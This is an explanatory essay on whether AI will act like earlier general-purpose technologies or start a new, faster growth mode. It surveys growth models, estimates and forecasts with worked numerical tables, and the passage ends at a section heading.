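# AI as Another General-Purpose Technology or the Start of a New Growth Mode

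## Two views of AI and economic growth

Economists disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth. One view is that AI is the latest in a line of widely useful technologies, after steam, electricity and the computer, which made people much richer while the long-run growth rate stayed about the same. The other view is that AI will raise the growth rate, as farming and industry once did. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has spent his career studying the causes of long-run growth, considers both possibilities in two scenarios, "business as usual" and acceleration.

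### The two percent record

Economists usually measure living standards by output per person, which is gross domestic product (GDP) corrected for inflation and divided by population. GDP is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, which has multiplied it almost twentyfold. Growth of 1 percent a year would have multiplied it by less than five.

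Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder then named Open Philanthropy, defines the frontier as the countries with the highest levels of technology and output per person. Frontier growth is growth in those countries' output per person. Poorer countries can grow much faster for decades, partly by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, but this catch-up growth doesn't show how fast the leaders could grow. The United States usually stands in for the frontier, and its growth has been unusually steady. Davidson counts the Great Depression as the only real departure from the U.S. trend, but finds the pattern less striking for England and for Western Europe as a whole. The 2 percent trend is therefore an observation about one country's history, and nobody has shown it to be a law.

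Output per person can rise because people have more equipment, or because they get more out of the equipment they have. Economists use two measures of productivity to tell these apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, explains them with three firms that dig trenches. Alice's ten workers dig a mile a day by hand. Bob's two workers dig the same distance with an excavator that costs as much as eight workers. Bob's labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is five times Alice's. But his total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, is the same as hers, because the excavator costs as much as the labour it saves. Carlos has the same inputs as Bob but digs a mile and a half a day, perhaps because of better scheduling or more skill with the machine. Only total factor productivity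 isolates that kind of gain.

For a whole economy, total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. A company that pays as much for AI services as it saves in wages is in Bob's position. Its workers look far more productive, but it gets no more from its inputs as a whole. US labour productivity has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1947.

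### General-purpose technologies and growth modes

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies*, gave a name to the few technologies that seem to drive whole eras of growth. A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, collides with the name of OpenAI's models, in which the letters stand for "generative pre-trained transformer".)

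A growth mode is a long period with its own characteristic growth rate and mechanism of growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides human history into three modes: hunting, farming and industry. Many things grow faster than the economy as a whole, but nearly all of them slow down as the size of the economy limits them. On Hanson's account, a new mode begins in the rare case where the fast-growing part transforms the rest, so that the whole economy speeds up to match it.

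These categories overlap. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) lists electricity and the internet as general-purpose technologies, but also the domestication of plants and the factory system, which came at the start of farming and of industry. Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology therefore does not settle the dispute. Baily and colleagues find that generative AI meets the criteria, but conclude only that it will probably raise the level of productivity. They leave open how much it will raise the growth rate, and for how long.

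### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect permanently raises output, but the growth rate eventually returns to what it was. Baily and colleagues give the example of the light bulb. As workplaces adopted electric light, people could see better and had fewer accidents, and productivity grew faster for a while. Once every workplace had light bulbs, the gain remained but the extra growth stopped. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

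To people living through them, a new general-purpose technology and a new growth mode can look the same for a long time. Suppose output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and that AI raises it by 20 percent over 15 years and then adds nothing more. Spread evenly, the gain adds about 1.2 percentage points a year, so growth runs at about 3.2 percent for 15 years and then drops back to 2. Suppose instead that AI raises growth to the same 3.2 percent permanently. With output per person starting at 100, the paths are as follows.

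| Year | Without AI | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 135 | 162 | 162 |
| 30 | 181 | 217 | 261 |
| 50 | 269 | 323 | 494 |

The two AI columns are identical until year 15, so an economist in year 14, even with perfect statistics, could not tell from the growth rate which path the economy was on. They would need other evidence about why output was rising. Fifteen years is also a realistic length for a technology boom, the period of faster growth while a new technology spreads, which typically lasts one or two decades.

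A general-purpose technology can prolong such a boom. Baily and colleagues describe its effect as a series of overlapping light bulbs. The electric motor, for example, first replaced the belts that drove factory machines, and then let firms rearrange the factory, which brought a further gain. They distinguish this from an invention in the method of invention, such as the compound microscope, which makes research itself more productive. They expect such inventions to bring a more sustained rise in productivity growth because they make new ideas easier to find. They judge generative AI to be both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention.

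Small differences in the rate matter because growth compounds.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Multiple after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 2 |
| 4.7 percent | 15 years | 5 |
| 15 percent | 5 years | about 130 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 9,700 |

Output per person in the most advanced economies has historically grown by 2 percent a year. The other three rates usually refer to total output, which also rises with population. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, reports that US GDP grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. In the paper's most extreme scenario, growth reaches about 15 percent in 2030. Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30 percent growth in world output.

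### The case for business as usual

Since the 1870s, the US economy has absorbed electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, yet growth has stayed close to 2 percent. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) suggests that this is because ideas get harder to find. An economy with only the steam engine or only electricity would soon have run into diminishing returns, so it needed the next big idea to maintain its growth rate. The 2 percent trend may therefore be a series of level effects, with AI as the latest, allowing the trend to continue for perhaps another 50 years.

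Like AI, many earlier technologies automated part of the work of finding new ideas, through better scientific instruments and equipment, yet the long-run growth rate apparently did not change. Jones makes this point in the published version of the essay, in a passage quoted in full by Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that printed it. This history weakens the argument that AI will speed up growth simply because it can do research.

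Two other considerations support the same view. First, new technologies spread slowly. Jones (2026) estimates, in the slides for a talk also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Second, production has weak links, which are essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output however much the other tasks improve. Everyone with a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but productivity has not risen in proportion.

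On this view, AI could matter a great deal and still leave the growth rate unchanged, because growth might otherwise have fallen, and there are signs that it would have. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, puts US labour productivity growth at 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent since, and suggests that the gains from the last set of general-purpose technologies are running out. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that, across countries and periods, total factor productivity grows by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. An economy that adds 2 points every year grows by 2 percent at 100 but by only 1 percent at 200. If they are right, the percentage growth rate falls over time unless something keeps raising it.

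ITIF holds the long-wave version of this view. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is at the low end of those consistent with the view. He estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 points.

### The case for acceleration

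The opposing case depends on who or what produces ideas. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but one new idea can make them all more productive. Living standards therefore depend on the total stock of ideas, which has so far grown because more and more people have looked for new ones.

Davidson bases the strongest form of the growth-mode view on this point. For most of the last 10,000 years, growth sped up through a feedback loop: more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. This broke the link from output to population, and frontier growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI systems that could replace people in both ordinary production and research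 would restore the loop, because output can buy more AI systems directly. Davidson expects by default that growth would then accelerate as it did before 1880.

If this account is right, the 150-year record is a much weaker objection. Electricity and the computer arrived while the loop was broken, and neither could replace the people who did the research. The record is therefore better evidence about technology that helps researchers than about technology that replaces them, and its relevance to AI depends largely on whether AI remains a tool or comes to act as an economic agent.

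In Jones's acceleration scenario, AI takes over most programming, then helps to write better algorithms and design better chips. These advances produce billions of virtual research assistants that can do anything a human assistant could do over a video call. The assistants automate most cognitive work and, among other things, design better robots, which take over physical work. Jones does not regard any step as certain, but sees no point at which the process has to stop.

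Those who have argued that explosive growth is possible include Davidson, Anton Korinek, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Their confidence varies; Davidson calls explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Jones, whose work is largely about the 2 percent growth trend, leans towards expecting growth to accelerate over 25 years, but not over five.

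### The range of outcomes

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts published forecasts into growth paths, which span the range between the two scenarios. Acemoglu's forecast is the lowest, adding 1.25 percent to output over ten years, or 0.12 percent a year, which is too little to notice among ordinary economic fluctuations. Another path adds 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year, before growth returns to its historical trend of 2.07 percent. This is a technology boom that raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. In a higher path, growth climbs steadily from 2 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045 and stays there. Aschenbrenner's forecast is the highest, with growth of 30 percent a year or more by the end of this decade. The paper also includes a forecast by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about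 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone. His forecast illustrates that the largest changes may not show up in the growth rate beforehand.

A lasting but modest rise in growth falls somewhere between the two views, and it may not be visible early. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate an economy in which growth keeps accelerating for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5 percent or more, yet output is only 4 percent above the old trend by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. The permanent change is almost invisible for the first 15 years, the opposite of the worked case, in which a level effect looked permanent for that long.

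The strict version of business as usual excludes explosive growth and any lasting rise above 2 percent a year, but allows a temporary boom, no visible change, or a slowdown. Many of its adherents would accept a looser version. Davidson's "standard story" covers everything from a marked slowdown to growth of about 4 percent a year, so a permanent move from 2 to 3 percent would refute only the strict version. The acceleration view excludes a permanent return to 2 percent once AI does most of the work of production and research. It does not require 30 percent growth, and it allows a decade or two without acceleration first. It is harder to refute with a few years of data than business as usual, because its defenders can always answer that AI has not yet automated enough.

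The next few years may therefore settle less of the debate than people on either side hope. Korinek and colleagues work through three scenarios, in which US GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in 2030. The lowest figure is roughly in line with Acemoglu's estimate, the middle one with forecasts that banks and consultants issued in 2023, and the highest with the literature on AI-driven acceleration. All three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Growth of 15 percent would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom, but growth of 5.4 percent could still fall back to 2 percent afterward, even though it would beat the best year of the dot-com era.

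Most forecasters expect something smaller than that. Tetlock and colleagues (2026) asked academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public about growth in 2030. The median answer in every group was 2.5 percent, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0 percent. Growth of 2.5 percent would be equally compatible with a mild boom and the early years of a slow acceleration.

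## Theory: what models of general-purpose technologies say about the growth rate

A few years of growth figures are not enough to distinguish a technology boom from a lasting acceleration. Models can help by setting out what would have to be true for growth to stay higher. In the main models of general-purpose technologies, a single new technology raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Long-run growth continues because other technologies follow. Whether AI could do more depends on how it changes idea production, the process that turns research effort and existing knowledge into new knowledge. A different family of models describes that process with a single equation.

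### Invention by producers and users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg built the first formal model of a general-purpose technology, circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. The model has one core technology, such as the semiconductor, and many industries that build products on it. Transistors, for example, went first into hearing aids, then radios, and later televisions and computers. The producer of the core technology decides how much to spend on improving it, and each industry decides how much to spend on improving its own products.

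The makers of a general-purpose technology and the firms that build on it each invent more when the other does. When chips get better, an extra dollar of research improves the computer more, so the computer maker does more research. Better computers raise the demand for chips, which gives the chip maker a reason to improve chips again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this link innovational complementarity.

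Markets do not make full use of a general-purpose technology. One reason is that no single price fully rewards both the chip maker and the computer makers who buy from it. If the chip maker charges more than a chip costs to make, computer makers keep less of the gain from their own inventions, so they invent less. If it charges only the cost, it earns nothing from its own inventions. User industries also benefit one another without being rewarded for it. When car makers put more chips in cars, the chip market grows, chips improve and the makers of hearing aids benefit, but car makers have no reason to count that benefit when they set their research budgets. Both chip makers and user industries therefore innovate "too little, too late", and some industries that could have used the core technology never adopt it.

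A large customer can narrow the gap. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department was willing to pay for electronic components more advanced than manufacturers could then make, which may have helped every later buyer. Good information helps too. In the early 1990s, makers of personal computers knew roughly when Intel would release its next processor and how fast it would be, so they could start designing machines for it before its release. In a version of the model where the two sides take turns innovating, better forecasts of each other's plans bring larger improvements at every step and a higher final level of technology.

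If chips suddenly become cheaper to improve, the chip maker upgrades its chips, the user industries upgrade their products in response, and the chip maker responds in turn. The economy grows faster while these upgrades continue, but they eventually stop at a new, higher equilibrium, so the change has a level effect and doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect the link between a technology's producers and its users to be strongest early in the technology's era and to weaken later, until another technology takes over.

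Their model covers only the core technology and its users, so their conclusions about growth in the whole economy are inferences from part of it. For AI, the model gives reasons to think that governments and large customers could make the gains bigger or bring them forward, but no reason to expect permanently faster growth.

### Sowing and reaping

Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg then put the idea into a model of the whole economy. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), growth comes in two-phase cycles, each of which begins when a new general-purpose technology appears. Firms cannot use the technology profitably yet, because it needs complementary inputs, such as machines and components designed for it. *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth* (2003) explains in a summary of the model that inputs developed for its predecessor do not fit.

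During the sowing phase, firms keep producing with the old technology while they move resources into developing inputs for the new one. Those resources no longer produce goods, so output and productivity grow slowly or fall. The reaping phase starts once there are enough new inputs to make switching worthwhile. Output and productivity then grow faster until the next technology arrives and a new sowing phase begins.

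Repeating the cycle does not raise average growth. Suppose each technology eventually raises output per person by 80 percent and a new one arrives every 30 years. Growth might run at 0.5 percent a year for ten years of sowing and 2.7 percent for twenty years of reaping, which averages 2 percent a year in every cycle. A longer or deeper slump changes the path within the cycle, but the average depends only on how much each technology adds and how often a new one arrives.

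After a decade of disappointing figures, the jump in the growth rate of more than two percentage points between years 10 and 11 could easily be mistaken for the start of a new growth mode.

The cycle is less sharp when industries adopt the technology at different times. Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996), in *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, let each industry adopt in turn, which produces a series of smaller two-phase cycles. After the last industry adopts, all of them return to research together, and this "second wave" brings a period of sustained growth. One technology can therefore produce several accelerations, decades apart, so a late acceleration would be no better evidence of a growth effect than an early one.

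Economists disagree about how seriously to take the slump. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey argue in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that the early models produce slumps and surges because their designers wanted to explain them. In these models the economy uses only one general-purpose technology at a time, so the technology's ups and downs become the economy's. Everyone in these models also recognises the technology when it arrives and can predict its value over its whole life, which nobody could have done for the steam engine or the computer.

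Bekar and colleagues prefer to define general-purpose technologies by six technological characteristics, excluding effects on the wider economy. The laser meets their definition, yet it fitted so easily into existing factories, shops and hospitals that it caused no visible disruption. If they are right, knowing that AI is a general-purpose technology does not help predict whether growth will first dip, later surge or do neither.

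### What happens when no new technology arrives

In the early models, new technologies arrive from outside the economy without anyone having to discover them. Later models include the discovery process, so a modeller can run a more useful test by stopping new general-purpose technologies from arriving and seeing what happens to growth.

*How to Sow and Reap as You Go* (van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, 2003) models basic research as occasionally discovering the core of a possible general-purpose technology, to which applied research then adds further inventions. Some candidates attract too few of these inventions and fail. A successful one draws researchers out of basic research and into applications, which delays the discovery of its successor. As the best applications run out, further ones become less profitable, and researchers return to basic research. Output growth therefore moves in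 cycles, even without a slump caused by adoption.

Over the long run, growth in this model fades to zero even though new technologies keep arriving, because each one adds less to output than the one before. All the technologies work together to produce a single final good, so each new one is a smaller share of the total. Bekar and colleagues call this contrary to the evidence, since electricity mattered no less than the water wheel and competed with steam instead of simply adding to it. The objection is fair, but the model still shows that a steady supply of new general-purpose technologies guarantees steady growth only if the new ones are as important, in percentage terms, as the old.

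The Canadian economists Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey reach a more hopeful result in *Gpt-Driven, Endogenous Growth* (2006). In their model, a succession of general-purpose technologies keeps growth going, even though every input runs into diminishing returns. Research produces these technologies, but nobody knows in advance when the next one will come or how much it will be worth. A fuller version from 2011 has three sectors: pure research develops general-purpose technologies, applied research finds uses for them, and a third sector makes goods. Several technologies can be in use at once, sometimes competing and sometimes helping one another, as electricity helped the computer.

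Carlaw and Lipsey ran the 2011 model many times, and Bekar and colleagues describe the results. When no further general-purpose technologies arrive, the existing ones keep improving for a while, and applied research keeps producing uses for them. Both eventually meet diminishing returns, so growth slows and then stops. When new general-purpose technologies arrive again, growth revives and continues indefinitely.

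The arrival of a single technology has no consistent effect on the growth rate. At any time some technologies are young and others are mature, and their effects on overall growth usually cancel out. Growth surges visibly only when several technologies develop together or when one is unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

A technology can be essential to growth without speeding it up. Bekar and colleagues illustrate this with investment. If a country keeps adding machines of the same kind, each new machine adds less to output than the last, and growth dies away. A new technology raises the return on the next machine, which encourages more investment, which lowers the return again. If these forces balance, the return stays level and growth continues without speeding up. Growth would have fallen without the new technology, but statistics don't show this because they record only the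 growth that occurred.

Calling AI "one more general-purpose technology" is therefore a forecast that growth will continue, which fits Jones's suggestion that the 2 percent trend is a series of level effects. An AI as important as electricity, arriving on the usual schedule, would continue the series. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* likewise argues, for computing, that sustained productivity growth comes from exploiting a sequence of new technologies.

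These models cannot show that the long-run growth rate must be 2 percent. In *Towards a Theory of TFP*, Carlaw and Lipsey chose their parameters so that growth would average about 2 percent, with a new technology every 30 to 35 periods. Their simulations do show that growth can average 2 percent over many technologies while varying from one technology's lifetime to the next, with no general tendency for each new technology to raise it.

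They also warn against inferring technological progress directly from total factor productivity. Developing a technology and reorganising firms around it uses resources, which the statistics count as inputs. In every simulation, total factor productivity grew more slowly than technology itself. When reorganisation was costly, productivity growth tended to be low just as the new technology was spreading fastest. Carlaw and Lipsey looked for the same pattern in 16 rich countries, using improvements in the quality of investment goods as their measure of technology. The relationship between this measure and productivity growth was negative in most of the countries but statistically significant in only two, so the evidence for this part of the theory is weak.

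### When ideas get harder to find

Models of general-purpose technologies describe particular inventions in some detail. A second family of models ignores the differences between inventions and treats knowledge as a single quantity, which makes it easier to see what sets the long-run growth rate. The central equation is:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of useful knowledge. In the simplest versions, output per person rises in proportion to it. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The other three symbols describe how research works:

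- δ (delta) is the efficiency of research, or how much a given effort yields from a given stock of knowledge.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their results.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, each doubling of knowledge cuts the growth that a given research effort produces to a quarter.

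Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. More research pushes the growth of knowledge up, at a rate of λn. But as knowledge grows, at a rate that can be called g, new ideas become harder to find, and this pulls growth down at a rate of βg. Growth is steady only when the two forces are equal, so that βg = λn. Long-run growth is therefore:

g = λn/β

Growth cannot stay above this rate for long, because ideas then get harder to find faster than research effort expands, and growth slows. If growth is below this rate, research effort expands faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth rises.

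Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Growth is endogenous because it comes from research inside the economy, but its long-run rate depends on n, which the model takes as given. As long as people do the research, n cannot exceed population growth forever. A country can move a larger share of its workers into research, as rich countries have done for decades, but that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Once it stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population.

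The efficiency of research, δ, does not appear in the formula for long-run growth. If AI makes every researcher permanently twice as productive, growth speeds up at first, but the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas sooner, and growth returns to λn/β.

The table below shows the size of the effect for illustrative numbers. Research effort grows by 4 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, so growth is initially 2 percent. In year 0 the efficiency of research doubles. For comparison, the last two columns show an economy where ideas do not get harder to find (β is zero), research effort is constant and growth is also initially 2 percent.

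| Years after research efficiency doubles | Growth, β = 2 | Knowledge relative to old trend, β = 2 | Growth, β = 0 | Knowledge relative to old trend, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.15 | 4.0% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 2.6% | 1.25 | 4.0% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 1.37 | 4.0% | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.41 | 4.0% | 7.39 |

When β is 2, half of the extra growth has disappeared after ten years and nearly all of it after fifty. Knowledge settles about 41 percent above its old trend. People living through such a large gain could reasonably call it a revolution, but it is a level effect and doesn't permanently raise the growth rate.

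### When they do not

The last two columns of the table show Paul Romer's 1990 growth models, which set β to zero. In these models, each discovery makes the next one easier by just enough to keep growth constant for a given number of researchers. The growth rate is δR^λ, so doubling δ permanently doubles growth, and any other lasting improvement in research also raises it permanently. If Romer is right, a single AI system that made scientists more productive could start a new growth mode.

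Jones raised the main objection in 1995. If growth depends on the number of researchers, it should rise as their number rises. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. With λ equal to one, Romer's model implies that growth should have risen fivefold, from 2 percent to about 10 percent, but it did not rise. Jones proposed the semi-endogenous version, in which constant growth requires a growing research effort.

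Romer's version also needs β to be exactly zero, which would be a remarkable coincidence. With a constant number of researchers, growth keeps slowing if β is even slightly positive, and accelerates without limit if β is slightly negative, so that discoveries make later ones much easier.

Other theorists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, developed models in which a lasting rise in research efficiency can permanently raise the growth rate, but more researchers do not necessarily mean faster growth. In these models, a larger economy also makes more kinds of products. If the number of products grows in proportion to the number of researchers, the research effort per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. But this result depends on the number of products keeping pace with population almost exactly, which is another coincidence.

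The post-war record is therefore strong evidence against Romer's original version and weaker evidence against these later ones. Semi-endogenous growth fits the record with fewer special assumptions. It also makes permanent acceleration harder to argue for, because one improvement in research, however large, is not enough to produce it.

### What could raise growth for good

In the semi-endogenous model, repeated improvements in research efficiency can raise long-run growth, though a single improvement cannot. If research efficiency, δ, keeps rising at a steady average rate of d per year, long-run growth becomes (λn + d)/β. This roughly connects the two families of models, because each new general-purpose technology raises δ by giving researchers new things to work on, and a regular succession of them keeps δ growing. The economy in Carlaw and Lipsey's 2006 model has a fixed stock of land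 and labour, much like an economy where n is zero, so it needs new technologies to keep growing at all.

Suppose again that λ is 1 and β is 2, but that research effort grows by only 1 percent a year. Suppose also that a new general-purpose technology arrives every 30 years and multiplies the efficiency of research by 2.5. Long-run growth then averages 2 percent a year. The table uses illustrative figures to show what happens when one of these assumptions changes.

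| Case | Average long-run growth |
|---|---|
| A new general-purpose technology every 30 years | 2.0% |
| No more general-purpose technologies | 0.5% |
| A new general-purpose technology every 15 years | 3.6% |
| Every 30 years, and AI also doubles research efficiency every 10 years | 5.5% |
| Every 30 years, and research effort grows by 5 percent a year | 4.0% |
| Every 30 years, and research effort grows by 20 percent a year | 11.5% |

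The top row still describes the economy if AI is simply the next technology in the series, but growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent if AI is the last one, however impressive it turns out to be.

Faster arrival of general-purpose technologies would raise growth if each remained as valuable as before. AI might help scientists find the next one sooner. But in Van Zon and his co-authors' model, a successful technology draws researchers into applications, which delays its successor. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model suggests that if new technologies arrived faster than firms could develop the inputs to use them, the economy would spend most of its time developing inputs rather than benefiting from them. If AI systems could do enough research for both basic and applied work, they would reduce the delay in finding new technologies, but not necessarily the time firms need to develop inputs.

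Repeated inventions in the method of invention would affect the growth rate more directly. The idea goes back at least to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 described hybrid corn as "the invention of a method of inventing". Hybrid corn was a way to breed a superior variety for each region, so one discovery led to many others. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg cite his idea as close to their own concept of a general-purpose technology, although a new method of invention need not spread beyond research.

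The semi-endogenous equation supports Baily and colleagues' view that such inventions have longer-lasting effects, but the extra growth in the earlier table still faded over decades. For the extra growth to be permanent, research methods would have to keep improving faster than they did in the past, because the 2 percent growth record already includes the gains from earlier research tools. This could happen if each generation of AI systems made scientists more productive by a similar percentage, but not if AI gave research one large boost and then levelled off.

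Research effort could also stop depending on population, which is the most powerful change in the semi-endogenous model because it removes the limit on n. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, R depends on how many of them an economy can build and run, and that number could grow far faster than the number of people. Falling birth rates could offset a small rise in n, since a shrinking population reduces research effort. A large rise would increase growth for as long as it lasted, even if ideas kept getting harder to find and no single invention was more important than electricity. If higher output also paid for more AI researchers, n would itself depend on growth, a feedback that also appears in models where machines replace labour.

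## Theory: growth when machines replace labour

More machines raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more machines. In today's economies this loop is too weak to keep growth going by itself, because the number of workers does not rise with the number of machines. In Davidson's example, giving workers more laptops raises output at first, but once everyone has one, nobody is left to use the next. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable, and AI systems that could do people's jobs would make labour accumulable again, as it was before birth rates fell.

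### When machines do all the work

The simplest model of full automation has one equation:

Y = A × K

Y is output in a year. K is the stock of capital, which now includes the AI systems and robots that do people's jobs. A is the amount that each unit of capital produces in a year, and better technology raises it. People invest a fraction s of output in new capital, while some of the old capital wears out, so:

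growth rate = s × A − depreciation rate

Suppose that A is 0.33, people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital worth $100 then produces $33 a year. Savings buy $6.60 of new capital and $5 of the old capital wears out, so capital grows by $1.60, or 1.6 percent. Output is proportional to capital, so it also grows by 1.6 percent a year, which is slower than the historical 2 percent even though machines have replaced every worker.

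If A doubles to 0.66, growth rises permanently to 8.2 percent. Doubling the saving rate to 40 percent has the same effect. In an economy that still needs workers, either change would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because there would be too few workers for the extra machines.

Technology will probably keep improving. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, adds steady improvement to the model. If A rises by a constant percentage each year, that percentage adds to growth and s × A keeps getting larger, so the growth rate itself rises every year. The table shows this for the same saving and depreciation rates.

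| Years after full automation | Growth, A constant | Growth, A improves 2 percent a year | Growth, A improves 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 5.0% | 22% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 6.8% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 120% |

Growth passes 30 percent after about 80 years in the third column and about 14 years in the fourth. Aghion and his co-authors call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which economists also call a singularity, output becomes infinite within a finite time. A singularity in a model means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it, since nobody expects output to become infinite.

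The value of A after full automation could be far from 0.33. Today's capital includes buildings and machines that need people to run them, while a computer that did a person's job would produce a great deal for its price. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that price at about $15,000 per worker in 2023. Their estimate is for hardware that matches the human brain, using a common guess that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. In their model, output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if people save at least 20 percent of it, even without technological progress. Growth of 30 percent at a 20 percent saving rate corresponds to an A of about 1.5 in the equation above, if depreciation is negligible.

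This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, then an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced to reach 30 percent growth. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so an error of that size would delay the result by only about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies, which may fall more slowly. A typical industrial robot cost about $100,000. They also ignore the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause.

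### How easily machines replace workers

Full automation is an extreme case. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examines what happens when people keep working alongside rapidly improving machines. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose machines become 10 percent cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and spending on machines falls relative to wages. If they use 12.5 percent more, the elasticity is about 1.25, and spending on machines rises relative to wages.

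Let α be the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and let h be the yearly rate at which machines improve. When firms pay each input what it adds to output, output grows as follows:

growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, the capital share rises as machines become more plentiful and approaches 100 percent. Labour drops out of the production function, which becomes Y = AK with A improving at rate h, and growth then accelerates without limit.

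With an elasticity of substitution below one, the capital share shrinks towards zero. Output ends up growing only as fast as the labour force, so output per person stops growing. Faster computers don't change this because the economy already has more computing than workers can use.

If the elasticity is exactly one, the capital share does not change and growth settles at a steady rate. With a capital share of one third and machines that improve by 10 percent a year, output per person grows by 5 percent a year.

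The capital share can take a long time to change. Suppose it starts at one third and the effective quantity of machines per worker rises a thousandfold. The share rises to two thirds if the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 1.25, and falls to 8 percent if it is 0.8.

Nordhaus simulates an economy with constant labour, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, and machines that improve by 10 percent a year. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200 percent a year in year 80. Wages rise even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital, because the economy is growing so fast that even workers' tiny share of it increases quickly. If machines improve more slowly, this acceleration happens much later.

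Easy substitution by consumers has a weaker effect. If people shift their spending towards whatever is becoming cheaper, growth in consumption rises towards the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry but doesn't exceed it. Nordhaus finds that only substitution in production can cause a singularity, because machines, unlike consumer goods, help to make more machines.

The elasticity in Nordhaus's simulation is always 1.25, so the economy is heading for an explosion from the start, and there is no moment at which AI arrives. For AI to begin a new growth mode in an economy not already on such a path, it would have to raise the elasticity. One reason it could, according to Nordhaus, is that steam and electricity were "multipliers of human work", whereas AI might replace human intelligence. For example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but replacing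 the last one removes the need for pilots altogether.

Nordhaus's tests on US data could not establish whether the elasticity is above or below one. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review that puts it between 0.45 and 0.87 for the United States. An elasticity that stayed in that range would imply stagnation. But these estimates are based on machines that could do only a small part of what people do, so they are weak evidence about machines that could do nearly all of it.

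### Automating one task at a time

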